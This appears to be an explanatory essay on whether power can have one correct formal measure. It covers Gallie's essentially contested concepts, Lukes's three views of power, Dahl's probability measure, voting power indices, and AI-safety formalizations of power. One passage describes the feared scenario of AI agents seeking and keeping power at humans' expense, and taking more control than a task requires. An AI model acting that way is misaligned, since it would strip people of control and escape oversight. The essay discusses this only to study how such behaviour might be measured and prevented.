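# Power as an essentially contested concept and the search for one correct formal measure

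## What the dispute is about and the terms it uses

In political philosophy, power is roughly the ability to affect what happens, especially to other people. Philosophers and social scientists have tried to define it more exactly since the 1950s. Some concluded that no exact definition can win general acceptance, because each one depends on value judgments about which reasonable people will always disagree. Researchers in AI safety, who study how to keep artificial systems from causing serious harm, began using the word later, and they want a formula for how much power an agent has. Whether any one formula could be the correct one depends on whether the argument against a generally accepted definition is right, and on exactly what it shows.

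Suppose Ana and Ben sit on a town council. Ana can have the town's benches painted in any of eight colours, and they stay green if she does nothing. Ben can keep the town's only hospital open, and it closes if he does nothing. Ben has no say over the benches, and Ana has none over the hospital. Which of them has more power?

Ana has more outcomes to choose from, but most people would probably say that Ben has more power because he has the one that matters. In *Power and Luck*, Lukes and Haglund (2005) generalize this reason, claiming that of two people, the one who can produce the more "significant" outcomes has more power overall. They add that the most natural way to assess significance is to look at how the outcomes affect people's interests, which requires value judgements. The judgement about a hospital is so widely shared that it is easy to overlook. But if Ben could save a disused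 chapel from demolition instead, a devout resident and an indifferent one could agree on every fact about what Ana and Ben are able to do and still disagree about which of them has more power.

### Measures and rankings

A formal measure of power is a mathematical rule that assigns a number or rank to how much power someone has in a described situation. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, built one from the number of goals a person can achieve, expressed in bits, where one bit is a single yes-or-no choice. Their full formula allows for uncertainty and the limits of human reasoning, but when a person can achieve any one of k goals with certainty, it reduces to log₂ k. For example, suppose the possible goals are the sixteen combinations of eight bench colours and a hospital being open or closed. If Ana can secure any one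 of eight combinations and Ben can secure either of two, she has 3 bits of power and he has 1.

The hospital's importance does not affect Ben's score. Heitzig and Potham intend this, because they want an artificial agent to be able to compute the score without guessing what the people concerned actually want. The hospital would still count elsewhere in their scheme, since a resident who dies for lack of treatment loses her own power. One awkward result is that the score depends heavily on the list of goals. If Ana gets a catalogue of eighty shades, her score rises from 3 bits to about 6.3, though few residents could tell the benches apart.

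A rule that multiplied each outcome by a weight for its importance to the residents would be just as formal, and would put Ben ahead. Such weights are normative parameters, meaning numbers in a formula that express a judgement about what matters. So putting a definition into mathematics does not by itself keep value judgements out of it.

Some formal measures rank positions without assigning them numbers. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) open to it. On his simplest definition, one position gives at least as much power as another if it offers every lottery the other offers. Ben can reach a town with green benches and an open hospital but Ana cannot, while Ana can reach one with red benches and a closed hospital but Ben cannot. Neither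 agent's set of lotteries contains the other's, so the definition does not rank their positions. If Ana took over Ben's vote, she could do everything that either of them can do now, and her new position would rank above both of their current positions.

Tarsney's rule yields a partial order. It is consistent (if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C), but it leaves some pairs unranked. A complete ranking also requires that, for any two positions, one ranks at least as high as the other. Being unranked is different from being equal. If Ana and Ben were equal, a ninth colour would put Ana ahead. Under the inclusion rule, Ana with nine colours outranks Ana with eight, but neither is ranked against Ben.

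Turning a partial order into a complete ranking requires a scalarization, a rule that assigns a single number to each set of possible futures. One such rule counts goals in bits, and another adds up weighted outcomes. Tarsney considers a third, which finds the highest probability the agent could give each set of outcomes and averages these probabilities. None of these rules reverses a ranking that follows from inclusion, but they can differ on pairs that inclusion leaves unranked, such as Ana and Ben.

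The same gap appears whenever power has several dimensions. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) wants to measure power to judge how much moral concern it deserves. He distinguishes its degree (how substantial and robust its effects on someone are), its scope (how much of that person's life it reaches) and its concentration (how many people one agent has power over). An official who can decide once whether you live has power of high degree but narrow scope, while a company that nudges a thousand of your small choices has power of low degree but wide scope. We can't rank the two without deciding how to weigh degree against scope.

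### Shared words and rival readings

Suppose one resident says Ana is more powerful because she has more options, and another says Ben is because his option matters more. They may disagree about something, or they may just be using one word for two things. A popular way to defend the view that they disagree comes from John Rawls, who separated a concept from its conceptions in *A Theory of Justice*. Brun (2022), in *Re-engineering contested concepts*, explains the idea with Rawls's example. For Rawls, the concept of justice is that institutions make no arbitrary distinctions between persons in assigning basic rights and duties, and that their rules strike a proper balance between competing claims. A conception of justice specifies which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper. People with rival conceptions share the concept, so they do not talk past each other. Similarly, the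 concept of power might be the ability to affect outcomes, and "more options" and "weightier options" would be two conceptions of it.

It is less clear that power has such a shared core. Lazar complains that writers on AI often assume everyone means the same thing by the word, when power to do something is quite different from power over somebody. The first is an ability that one agent can have alone, and the second is a relation between two parties. Ana's hold on the benches is mostly power to, while Ben clearly has power over the patients. Brun finds the same problem with freedom, where theorists cannot agree even on whether "free" describes a person or relates her to obstacles and actions. He concludes that Rawls's distinction explains fewer disputes than its users suppose, and suggests that people can genuinely disagree while sharing less, such as a set of clear cases. Haugaard (2010),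 in *Power*, gives up the single core and treats power as a family resemblance concept, a set of overlapping uses that includes power to, power over, legitimate power and domination. Bosworth, in *What Even is the Concept / Conception Distinction in Political Philosophy?*, suspects that every attempt to find something that logically holds the conceptions together backfires. "Concept" and "conception" are still useful for stating a disagreement, as long as nobody takes the shared core for granted.

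A descriptive word is used to report how things are, and an appraisive word is also used to judge them good or bad. The philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, contrasted two disputes about a picture. People who dispute whether it was painted in oils or tempera normally agree about what the words mean and need only examine the paint more closely. If they dispute whether it is a work of art, they probably disagree about what "work of art" should cover, and calling the picture one already praises it. Gallie called concepts of this second kind "essentially contested", meaning that their proper use involves endless but genuine disputes about their proper use.

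Power was not among Gallie's examples. Pennanen, in *The Dual Character of Essentially Contested Concepts*, counts four in the original paper (art, democracy, social justice and Christianity). Steven Lukes called power essentially contested in 1974. Power does not fit Gallie's account perfectly, because his concepts credit someone with a valued achievement, and calling Ben powerful is not a compliment. Values can still come in, because a speaker who neither praises nor blames Ben needs a view about hospitals before she can rank him above Ana.

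### What "neutral" can mean

People who ask for a neutral measure of power may want one whose definition contains no ethical terms. The political philosopher Ian Carter, interviewed by Annalisa Costella in *Grounding Equal Freedom* (2021), calls such a concept value-free, and holds that a concept either is value-free or is not. The bit count is value-free in this sense. So is a rule that scores Ana and Ben by how many residents each can keep alive, because it can be stated without ethical terms, even though whoever chose to count survivors rather than benches surely had an ethical reason.

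In his own work on measuring freedom, Carter gives an ethical argument for keeping ethics out of the formula. He holds that freedom is valuable as such, apart from the worth of the particular things one is free to do. If we score people's freedom by the worth of their options, he argues, we have measured only the worth of the options, and the word "freedom" adds nothing. Matthew Kramer, a legal and political philosopher, disagrees and multiplies the physical extent of a person's available actions by factors for their value. Carter's argument may not carry over to power. It rests on the idea that freedom is good to have whatever one does with it, whereas someone who worries about Ben's power is worried about the hospital.

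"Neutral" may also mean acceptable to people with different values. Carter's term is value-neutral, which he defines as not implying that any one of a given set of ethical positions is superior to the rest. This neutrality is relative to the set and comes in degrees. The survivor count relies on a value that nearly every ethical outlook shares, but the town's residents would disagree about a weight for saving the chapel. A value-free formula can fail to be value-neutral. For example, the devout resident may reject the bit count because it gives the chapel no more weight than the colour of a bench. Lukes and Haglund open their paper by asking whether people who disagree about the legitimacy of what the powerful do could still share one analysis of who has power. They answer that every conception of power is loaded, including those offered as purely analytical.

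In the most demanding sense, a measure is correct whatever it is used for. Carter comes near this with the term value-independence: a concept is value-independent if its definition can be justified by explanatory considerations alone, with no appeal to ethics. Radoilska, in *Distinguishing Value-Neutrality from Value-Independence*, credits Kramer with a similar distinction. But explaining things is itself a purpose, so a value-independent measure could still be purpose-relative, meaning correct or incorrect only for a stated use. For example, a surveyor who asks about a city's size wants its area and a water company wants its population, and neither number is the real size.

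Tarsney gives a case closer to power. He reasons that if we want to predict what an agent will do without knowing its goals, its power should depend only on how wide a range of outcomes it can bring about, not on which ones. He therefore lets outcomes swap labels before comparing two positions. Under this rule Ana does outrank Ben, because any two of her colours can stand in for "open" and "closed". This ranking is sensible for his purpose, because an agent whose goals are drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance, is at least as likely to prefer Ana's position as Ben's. The residents who named Ben, however, were not trying to predict what a random agent would choose.

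Confusing these senses has led to mistakes before. The economist Robert Sugden argued in 2003 that freedom cannot be measured because no value-neutral metric for action exists. Carter replied that Sugden had shown at most that no value-independent metric exists, since any choice of metric depends on some evaluative standpoint, and that this did not rule out a value-free metric.

### What "contested" can mean

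In the weakest sense, calling power contested means only that people disagree about how to use the word. Anyone can check this by reading what they write, and it would stop being true if they came to agree. This disagreement does not prevent measurement. The Earth had an age even when geologists disagreed enormously about what it was.

On a stronger reading, the criteria for using the word involve values, so nobody can apply it without judging what matters. Lukes and Haglund assert this about overall power. If they are right, no measure of overall power can be value-free, but people who share a value, as the town does with the hospital, may well agree on the ranking. Gallie thought that the structure of essentially contested concepts guaranteed that they were evaluative. *Essential Contestability and Evaluation* (Väyrynen 2014) examines that connection.

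Gallie's own thesis goes further, holding that the disputes he had in mind are "not resolvable by argument of any kind", though respectable arguments and evidence sustain them on every side. On this reading, no use of the word can be shown to be best. Showing that values are involved is not enough to establish this, because one would also have to show that argument cannot settle the values. The thesis also does not imply that all uses are equally good, since a conception on which the town cat has more power than Ben is hopeless by anyone's standards. Pennanen warns that many later writers say "contestable" where Gallie said "contested", and the two are not interchangeable. A concept could be open to dispute while nobody is disputing it. Gallie's formulation does not settle whether his thesis, if it holds for power, also rules out a best measure for one stated purpose.

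### Why AI safety researchers want a measure

Researchers want a measure of power largely because of a fear that Carlsmith (2022) set out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, that capable artificial agents with badly chosen objectives might try to gain and keep power, and humans might lose theirs. A measure could help researchers predict this behavior if agents with very different goals tend to choose whatever ranks higher on it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) uses a measure called POWER for this purpose, defined as an agent's average ability to achieve goals drawn from an assumed distribution. A measure could also help evaluators tell whether a system has taken more control than its task required. Finally, it could define what a system should preserve. Heitzig and Potham propose artificial agents whose objective is to protect and increase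 the power of the humans around them, building partly on empowerment, an older measure of an agent's control over its surroundings.

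## Two formulas for power, 1954 and 1957, and what they left to judgement

In the 1950s, political scientists tried to measure power with formulas, mostly in legislatures and committees. In *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954), the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik observed that people who redesign a legislature can seldom predict the effects of the new rules, and that a voting system can have a hidden mathematical bias its designers never intended. They therefore wanted to calculate each member's power from the rules alone, as a first step towards judging whether a system protects minorities and represents people fairly.

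The Council of Ministers of what is now the European Union soon supplied an example. From 1958 to 1972 France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes. Every country except Luxembourg had an even number of votes, so their combined votes for a proposal were always even. If that total was below 12, it was at most 10, and Luxembourg's one vote could not bring it to 12. Felsenthal and Machover (2003) point out in *A Priori Voting Power* that Luxembourg could therefore never affect the outcome, although it had half as many votes as Belgium.

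### Counting orders and counting swings

Suppose Ana has two votes on a committee, Ben and Carla have one each, and a motion needs three of the four votes. The members declare their support one at a time, and the pivotal member is the one whose votes bring the total to at least three, turning a losing coalition into a winning one. A member's Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all possible orders in which he or she is pivotal. Three members can declare in six orders. When Ana goes first, whoever comes second is pivotal, so Ben is pivotal in one order (Ana, Ben, Carla) and Carla in one (Ana, Carla, Ben). In the other four orders Ana is pivotal, because Ben and Carla have only two votes between them. Ana's index is therefore 2/3, and Ben and Carla get 1/6 each. For n members the method is the same with n! orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1).

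The American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed a simpler count in 1965. The Supreme Court had recently ruled that one person's vote should be worth about as much as another's, and Banzhaf doubted that legislatures could comply by giving their members different numbers of votes. He measured a legislator's power by the number of voting combinations in which that legislator could change the result by changing his own vote. Dubey and Shapley (1979), in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*, call this a swing. Ana's committee has three winning coalitions, which are Ana with Ben, Ana with Carla, and all three. Ana is decisive in each of them, because nothing passes without her. Ben is decisive only in the first and Carla only in the second, since the full committee still has three votes if either one leaves. The counts are 3, 1 and 1. Including the losing combinations doubles every count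 and doesn't change the ratios. Banzhaf's followers divided each count by the total, which gives 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

The two methods treat the same occasions as decisive for each person but weight them differently. Ana is decisive when only Ben supports the motion, when only Carla does, and when both do. Banzhaf counts each of these once. The Shapley–Shubik method counts the last one twice, because Ben and Carla can arrive ahead of Ana in either order. Ana therefore scores 4 instead of 3, while Ben and Carla still score 1 each.

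Whether that occasion deserves double weight depends on how people vote. If each member decides by tossing a coin, all combinations of Ben's and Carla's votes are equally likely, and Ana is decisive in three cases out of four. If instead the members share a leaning towards each motion, equally likely to fall anywhere from hostile to enthusiastic, Ben and Carla are more likely to agree with each other, and Ana's chance of being decisive is exactly 2/3. Philip Straffin derived the Shapley–Shubik index from an assumption of this kind in 1977. We can't tell from the committee's rules which assumption to make. Banzhaf at first said he was making no assumption about how likely the combinations were, but Felsenthal and Machover argue in *Voting Power Measurement* (2004) that without one he had no grounds for counting them all equally.

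Riker's *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* (1964) considers a committee with 50, 49 and 1 votes under majority rule. This is equivalent to Ana's committee, since the largest member needs one partner and the other two cannot win without her. Riker gave credit for belonging to the winning coalition, instead of only for being the last to join, and got 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7. He could recover the Shapley–Shubik numbers by assigning a utility of 1 to being pivotal and 0 to anything else. So the 2/3 figure depends partly on treating the last person to join as the only one who gains anything. That might be true of someone who can set her own price for joining, but it is much less obviously true of someone casting an ordinary vote.

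### The claim that only one index is consistent

Shapley and Shubik asserted, in italics, that any scheme other than theirs for dividing up power in a committee "leads to logical inconsistency". If that were right, it would come close to establishing one correct formal measure, at least for voting.

Shapley and Shubik's evidence was a theorem that Shapley had published in 1953 about cooperative games, in which groups of players form coalitions to earn a payoff. In their footnote, they say that any rival scheme would break one of two conditions. Symmetry requires that members in equal positions get equal power. Additivity requires that evaluating a system of two independent parts as a whole gives the same distribution as evaluating the parts separately.

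Felsenthal and Machover say the claim is false. Shapley's proof covers all cooperative games, where a coalition can be worth any amount. In a voting game, a coalition is worth 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses. If two voting games are added together, a coalition that wins both is worth 2, so the sum is not a voting game, and a proof that relies on such sums fails here. Pradeep Dubey gave a correct proof of uniqueness in 1975, but it needed a different condition, which Felsenthal and Machover do not find compelling for voting power. Four years later, Dubey and Shapley derived Banzhaf's index from axioms as well. Such proofs can show that certain conditions single out one formula, but not that those are the right conditions for power.

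### Influence and prizes

In 1971 the sociologist James Coleman objected that the Shapley–Shubik index treated power as a share of the spoils, when committees seldom divide spoils among the winners and usually decide whether to take an action that brings its own consequences. Most of the field ignored him. In 1998 Felsenthal, Machover and William Zwicker made the distinction explicit. They separated voting power as influence, a voter's potential to affect whether a proposal passes, from voting power as a prize, the share a voter can expect of a fixed reward that the winning side splits among its members. On this account Banzhaf's count measures influence and the Shapley–Shubik index measures the expected prize.

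A party that bargains its way into government is seeking ministries as a prize, but a council voting on whether to close a hospital has no prize to hand out, because the closure affects everyone, including those who voted against it.

The difference shows up when the rules change. Three members might have one vote each, with two votes needed to pass a motion. If everyone votes by coin toss, a member is decisive when the other two disagree, which happens half the time. If the motion needs all three votes, a member is decisive only when the other two both say yes, which happens a quarter of the time. The British geneticist Lionel Penrose built a measure on this probability in 1946, long before Banzhaf, and it halves when the committee moves to unanimity. The Shapley–Shubik index stays at 1/3, because three equal members must get equal shares of a whole. That is sensible if they are splitting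 a pot of money, but for the hospital vote it does not show that each member has become less able to get anything done.

Felsenthal and Machover had themselves shared this confusion. In 1995 they concluded that the Shapley–Shubik index was the only reasonable one, because a voter who takes over somebody else's votes can score lower on Banzhaf's index. In a committee with weights 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and a quota of 11, the first member's share falls from 11/23 to 17/36 after annexing one of the single votes. The share falls even though the member's probability of being decisive rises from 33/64 to 34/64, because some of the others gain proportionally more. Three years later they reversed their verdict.

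The distinction explained why the two indices diverge and cleared up many errors, but it mostly shifted the dispute. Anyone choosing an index now has to decide whether the body is dividing a prize or settling a policy, and real parliaments do both. Felsenthal and Machover also note that there is no generally accepted theory of how three or more people bargain, and they suspect that power over a prize may not be a coherent enough notion to measure. Straffin's derivation adds a further complication because it yields the Shapley–Shubik index as a measure of influence. Felsenthal and Machover answer that it does so only by making the voters behave like clones of one another, an assumption about people that goes beyond the rules.

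The same complaint applies to coin tossing. Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis, writing about the European Union, argued that indices which ignore what governments want are useless for understanding what the Council decides. Felsenthal and Machover concede that the indices do not describe the current influence of known voters on known issues, but defend using them to design constitutions, where the aim is "not descriptive but prescriptive" and the designer should ignore who happens to agree with whom. They compare equality of this kind of power with equality before the law, which does not promise equal results. This is a good defence of using the indices to design constitutions, but it gives no reason to use them to forecast next month's vote.

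A working paper co-written by the economist Mika Widgrén describes the field as split into two camps, one that models voters with given preferences and one that computes indices without considering preferences. *Voting Power*, a 2017 survey chapter, still presents several indices, each with its own probabilistic interpretation.

### Dahl's change in probability

Voting indices do not measure the power of a teacher over a student or a president over Congress. In *The Concept of Power*, Dahl (1957) wanted a definition that would cover such cases. He started from the intuition that one person, A, has power over another, B, if A "can get B to do something" that B would not have done without A, and that the power is greater the more A can do this. A policeman who makes drivers turn left has power over them, but a man on a street corner who "commands" them to keep to the right has none, because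 they would do so anyway.

To make this exact, let p₁ be the probability that B does x if A does some act w, and p₂ the probability that B does x if A does not. The amount of A's power over B, with respect to that act and that response, is

M = p₁ − p₂.

In Dahl's example, a student called Jones has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl asks him politely to read it and the chance stays the same, M is 0. If Dahl threatens to fail him and the chance rises to 99 in 100, M is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. M can also be negative, as when a father asks his son to stay home and mow the lawn and the request causes the son to go swimming instead.

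Parietti (2015), in *On the Concept of Power*, says that Dahl's may still be the standard definition, but objects that it is circular because "can get B to do" just means "has the power to get B to do". This is a fair criticism of the verbal definition. The formula avoids the problem on the surface, since it contains only two probabilities and no "can", but we need "can" again to decide which acts to consider. Dahl's threat scores 0.98 only because he can fail Jones. A different objection, which Steven Lukes made famous, is that A may have shaped what B wants, so B's behaviour when A does nothing is a misleading baseline.

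M is relative to a particular act and response, so it doesn't measure who is more powerful overall. Dahl thought an overall comparison should combine the range of responses someone can bring about, the number of people affected, and the change in probability, but he found no satisfying way to do this. He could get ten students to turn up for an exam on a Friday afternoon when they would rather have left town. The New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. Dahl asked whether he or the police had more power, and concluded that any answer would be arbitrary unless we first decide to treat the two relationships as comparable.

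Dahl met the same difficulty within each part. In his example, he can get his son to take a bath and brush his teeth, and his neighbour can get his own son to serve him breakfast in bed. The strictest rule Dahl considered ranks one range of responses above another only if it contains everything in the other and at least one thing more. Like Tarsney's inclusion rule, it leaves the two fathers unranked. Looser rules count responses, but the researcher must decide which ones to treat as equivalent. Counting people raises a similar problem, since no one would regard influence over 49 undergraduates as equal to influence over 49 senators. Only the change in probability can be ranked without such decisions, and only when the responses and the people are held fixed.

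Dahl therefore left "power comparable" undefined. Researchers have to say what they are treating as comparable, guided by the purpose of the ranking. Dahl thought some choices were much better than others. Local leaders in a Southern city had picked, from a list of forty people, the ten they would choose to decide a project, and a study had inferred from their answers that a small group ran the city. Dahl complained that the question lumped together taxes, schools and new industry, so nobody could tell whether the same people dominated all three.

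### The senator who follows the majority

With James March and David Nasatir, Dahl tried a version of the measure on 34 US senators who had served continuously from 1946 to 1954. The formula compares how the Senate behaves when a senator works for a bill with how it behaves when he does nothing, but no record existed of what senators did before a vote. So the researchers took each senator's recorded vote as evidence of the position he had held beforehand. They then compared senators in pairs, separately for foreign policy and for tax and economic policy. Ordinarily, Senator George ranked above Senator Knowland if bills passed more often with George in favour and Knowland against than the other way round.

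The results roughly matched what Dahl expected from general knowledge, and they bore out his worry about comparing power across issues. George ranked near the top on both taxes and foreign policy, but Senator Byrd ranked fourth on taxes and in the bottom third on foreign policy. Ranking the senators overall would require deciding how much weight to give each issue.

A worse problem came from using votes to measure influence. A senator with no views of his own who always guessed how the majority would vote, and voted the same way, would get the highest possible score without influencing anybody. Dahl called this senator a chameleon. A special case, the satellite, copies one powerful colleague and ranks as high as that colleague does. Dahl imagined Senator Hoey always following George, though he had no evidence that Hoey did. With good records of what senators did before the vote, a researcher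 could count chameleon behaviour as doing nothing, and the formula would then give sensible results. Dahl suspected that such records would rarely exist, and that if the Senate lacked them, more secretive institutions were unlikely to have them.

### Many definitions, each for its own study

Because of these difficulties, Dahl did not expect a single theory of power for a long time, if ever. He expected "a variety of theories of limited scope", each with a definition that suited its own research and differed in important ways from the others. He closed the paper with a dialogue in which an "operationalist", who defines concepts by the procedures used to measure them, proposes giving up the word "power" and speaking of Power 1, Power 2 and so on. A "conceptual" theoretician replies that M is still worth keeping as a standard, because it helps researchers see how their practical measures are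 defective.

The theoretician has a good reply to the chameleon problem, which is that we know the Senate ranking is wrong there because we can compare it with what M would have been. The reply doesn't work for the ten students and the police, because M itself gives no ranking there and there is no better measurement to aim at. So some of Dahl's many definitions are poor substitutes for a quantity that researchers could observe in principle, and others reflect different decisions about what to compare.

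Riker found the variety harder to accept. He compared five formal definitions, including Dahl's and the Shapley–Shubik index, counted at least four distinct meanings, and doubted that a more general formula could ever unite them. He imagined three people with equal chances to influence an outcome and no chance to influence one another. The Shapley–Shubik index gives each of them 1/3, while Dahl's formula gives them no power. Riker traced the conflict to two ideas of causation. Definitions like Dahl's treat a cause as a recipe for making something happen, while the other kind looks for the full set of conditions that explain an outcome. Riker admitted that his first impulse was to banish the word "power", but he settled for asking writers to state which idea of cause they were using, and recommended moving the usual definition towards control over outcomes.

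Dahl's reasons for accepting plural definitions of power were mainly about data and research aims, whereas Peter Morriss and Mark Haugaard later defended them on more philosophical grounds. On Dahl's account, two researchers with the same records and purpose would have little left to disagree about. Gallie thought disputes over art and democracy would survive that much agreement, so the claim that power is essentially contested needed an argument that Dahl had not given.

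## From Gallie's contested concepts to Lukes's claim about power, 1956–1974

Dahl responded to the variety of definitions of power by asking researchers to say what they were comparing and why. Gallie's paper, published a year earlier, gives a reason to doubt that this would end an argument over a word. He noticed that "democracy" and "work of art" serve different functions for different groups, and that people keep quarrelling even after they see this, because each group insists that the word's function for them is the proper one, or the only important one. Steven Lukes extended the argument to power in 1974.

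### A championship without scores

Gallie explains the idea with an invented sport, something like skittles, in which players bowl at a set of objects. One team puts nearly all its effort into speed, another into direction, and others into height, swerve or spin. The championship belongs to the team that plays best, and nobody can work this out by adding up points. There are no official judges and no season, so the team that people call champions today may lose the title tomorrow.

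The crowd decides who holds the title at any moment. Each team has a core of loyal supporters, and a fine performance or loud enough applause can win over floating supporters. The team with the largest and loudest following is the "effective" champion, and everyone can agree which team that is. Supporters of the other teams still call their own side "the true champions" and try to convert people, because they sincerely believe their side plays the game better. So the teams compete both for the title and over what a team should have to do to deserve it.

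Gallie draws seven conditions from this picture. "The champions" is an appraisive term, because it credits a team with a valued achievement. The achievement is internally complex, since every team's play mixes speed, direction and other qualities, but people judge the play as a whole. It is also variously describable, because one supporter can rank speed above direction and another can reverse them, and neither order is absurd. The achievement is open, because it can change with circumstances in ways nobody can predict. A different alley or poorer light may call for a kind of fast bowling that no one has seen yet.

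In a footnote, Gallie admits that people might eventually agree about a complex and variously describable achievement if experience showed that one way of weighing its parts persuaded everybody. The concept's openness prevents this, because a style that looks inferior today may show its merits under later conditions. He also explains there why the concept has to be appraisive. If people were only classifying facts, it would normally be silly to insist on one of several equally good schemes, but someone trying to persuade others of what is worth admiring has a reason to insist.

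The fifth condition requires each party to know that others contest its use of the word and to have some grasp of the standards they apply. Gallie says that such people use the word "aggressively and defensively". A supporter who had never heard that anyone valued direction could praise fast bowling without taking part in the dispute.

### One word for two ideas

Gallie recognizes that a merely confused concept could satisfy all five conditions. Two supporters arguing over who the champions are might be praising different things, one fast bowling and the other straight bowling. If they noticed, they could end the dispute by saying "best fast bowlers" and "best straight bowlers". He first replies that nobody would call a team the champions without believing that it was better than the others at the same game. But he grants that a critic could answer that this belief may be mistaken, since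 the teams might be playing different games without realizing it.

His considered reply adds two more conditions. The sixth is that every contesting use of the concept derives from an original exemplar whose authority all the parties accept. In the sport, every team learned by imitating one earlier team, or a tradition of teams, which all agree played the right way. The earlier team bowled fast and straight and with some spin, so its admirers can each continue something it really did while weighting its qualities differently. As circumstances change, following the exemplar means doing as well as it did, not just copying it. The seventh condition is that the competition plausibly sustains or develops the exemplar's achievement as well as anything could. The fast team would probably not have become so fast if it hadn't been trying to win supporters from the accurate team.

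The exemplar answers the charge of muddle well, since people trying to carry on the same thing have something to disagree about. It does not show that their disagreement is endless, so Gallie also claims that there can be no general principle for deciding which team has done most to advance the exemplar's way of playing. In the sport this is true more or less by stipulation, because he left out the points and the judges. For a real concept, someone has to show that no such principle exists, or at least that the obvious candidates fail.

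Gallie also makes the defence conditional. He thinks we would react very differently to the contest for the championship if it impoverished everyone involved or split them into savage political factions. He also concedes that rival uses of a concept can sometimes frustrate the activity they were supposed to encourage.

### The four live examples

None of Gallie's four concepts fits the conditions perfectly. He thinks the idea of a Christian life comes closest, since the churches acknowledge one exemplar and have disagreed about how to follow it for most of their history. Art has several traditions rather than a single exemplar. Social justice has just two main descriptions, one based on giving individuals what they merit and the other on cooperating to secure a decent life for everyone who takes part.

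Of Gallie's examples, democracy is the most useful for understanding power. People may take democracy to mean mainly that a majority can choose and remove the government, that citizens of any race, creed or sex can reach positions of leadership, or that citizens continuously take part in running things. Its exemplar is a long and rather vague tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality, whose best-known inspiration is the French Revolution. The paper mentions power itself only in passing, for example as something a democratic majority has over its government.

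Gallie thinks people can have good reasons to change sides in such disputes. In his example, a wavering supporter of one team watches a rival's performance and suddenly sees how much it has in common with the exemplar she always admired. She changes sides, and Gallie thinks she was justified, given what she knew and valued before. Committed supporters of her old team stay loyal, but the performance shakes them a little, and they expect their team to answer it. An argument can therefore have real force even for people it fails to convert. Gallie compares this with science and finds one large difference, that most scientific theories are eventually defeated decisively but essentially contested concepts never are.

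In a 2021 dissertation on Gallie's thesis, Pennanen sorts the seven conditions into those about what a word means and those about how people use it, a distinction that matters for any attempt to extend them. Pennanen concludes that the disputes are endless because people use the word to persuade one another in areas where reasonable people can decide differently, not because the concept has a special structure. If Pennanen is right, the same word might be essentially contested in an argument about who should answer for a town's dirty air and not contested at all in a forecast of how its council will vote.

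### Three views of power

By the time Lukes wrote, American political scientists had spent about twenty years arguing over who ran their cities. Dahl had studied decisions in New Haven on urban redevelopment, schools and party nominations, and found that different people prevailed in each area, so no single elite ruled. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in 1962 that power also works by keeping awkward issues from coming up for decision. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Lukes argued that both sides had missed a third possibility, that people may raise no complaint because somebody has shaped what they want or what they can imagine having.

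Lukes calls these the one-dimensional, two-dimensional and three-dimensional views of power. He holds that they interpret a single concept of power, just as Rawls's different conceptions of justice interpret a single concept of justice. He also argues that this concept of power is essentially contested.

1. A exercises power over B when A affects B against B's interests.
2. To identify cases of power, a researcher therefore has to decide what B's interests are.
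3. What counts as someone's interests is a moral and political question.
4. So every conception of power carries moral and political values.
5. So power is essentially contested, and disputes over its proper use have no end.

The definition in step 1, which Lukes later called a mistake, is narrower than Dahl's comparison of probabilities, under which a father who gets his son to see a dentist has power over him. Lukes reasoned that because we all affect one another constantly, a useful concept of power must pick out the effects that are significant in some way. In all three views, an effect is significant when it damages a person's interests.

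Step 3 rests on what we imply when we talk about interests. Saying that cleaner air is in your interest implies that you have some claim to it, though other considerations may outweigh that claim. Lukes distinguishes three positions in what he admits is an extremely crude sketch. A liberal takes people as they are and identifies their interests with what they actually want, as shown by the policies they support when they take part in politics. A reformist thinks the political system gives some people's wants too little weight, and so also counts wants that appear only indirectly, as grumbling or as demands that never reached the council. A radical thinks that people's wants may themselves come from a system that works against them, and identifies their interests with what they would want if they were able to make the choice. These positions go with the one-, two- and three-dimensional views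 of power, respectively.

Suppose a steel mill dirties the air of a town. The three views give different results depending on how the residents respond.

| What happens in the town | One-dimensional view (liberal) | Two-dimensional view (reformist) | Three-dimensional view (radical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents ask for a clean-air law, the mill opposes it, and the council votes it down | Power | Power | Power |
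| Residents grumble, and the mill's friends on the council keep the subject off the agenda | No power found | Power | Power |
| Nobody complains, but residents would want cleaner air if they knew what the smoke does and could choose free of the mill's influence | No power found | No power found | Power |

Three observers could agree on every event in the third town and still disagree about whether the mill has exercised any power there. Bachrach and Baratz wrote that if everyone in such a town seems content, a researcher cannot tell whether the consensus is genuine, and that perhaps only a philosopher could usefully analyse the problem. Lukes could not tell whether they meant that no power is at work in such cases or only that nobody could ever detect it.

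### The silence in Gary

Lukes's main evidence that researchers can study the third town comes from Matthew Crenson's 1971 book *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution*. Crenson compared two neighbouring cities in Indiana, Gary and East Chicago, which had similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. US Steel had built Gary and still dominated it, and the city had a strong party organization, while East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party. US Steel hardly ever intervened in Gary's politics. One campaigner remembered its executives agreeing that the pollution was terrible and then doing nothing to help or oppose the campaign. Crenson concluded that the company's reputation was enough to keep the issue from arising.

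Lukes says that anyone who claims to find power behind a silence must show that people would have thought or acted differently without A's influence, and must identify the mechanism by which A prevented it. The political scientist Raymond Wolfinger had objected that if people fail to act as a theory of their interests predicts, we can't tell whether power stopped them or the theory is wrong. East Chicago helps a little with this problem, because similar people there demanded cleaner air and no single company was dominant. But with only two cities, we can't separate the effect of having one big company from the effect of having a strong party. Crenson also used interviews with political leaders in 51 cities and found that the issue tended not to flourish where industry had a reputation for power, but Lukes notes that most of the correlations were between 0.20 and 0.40.

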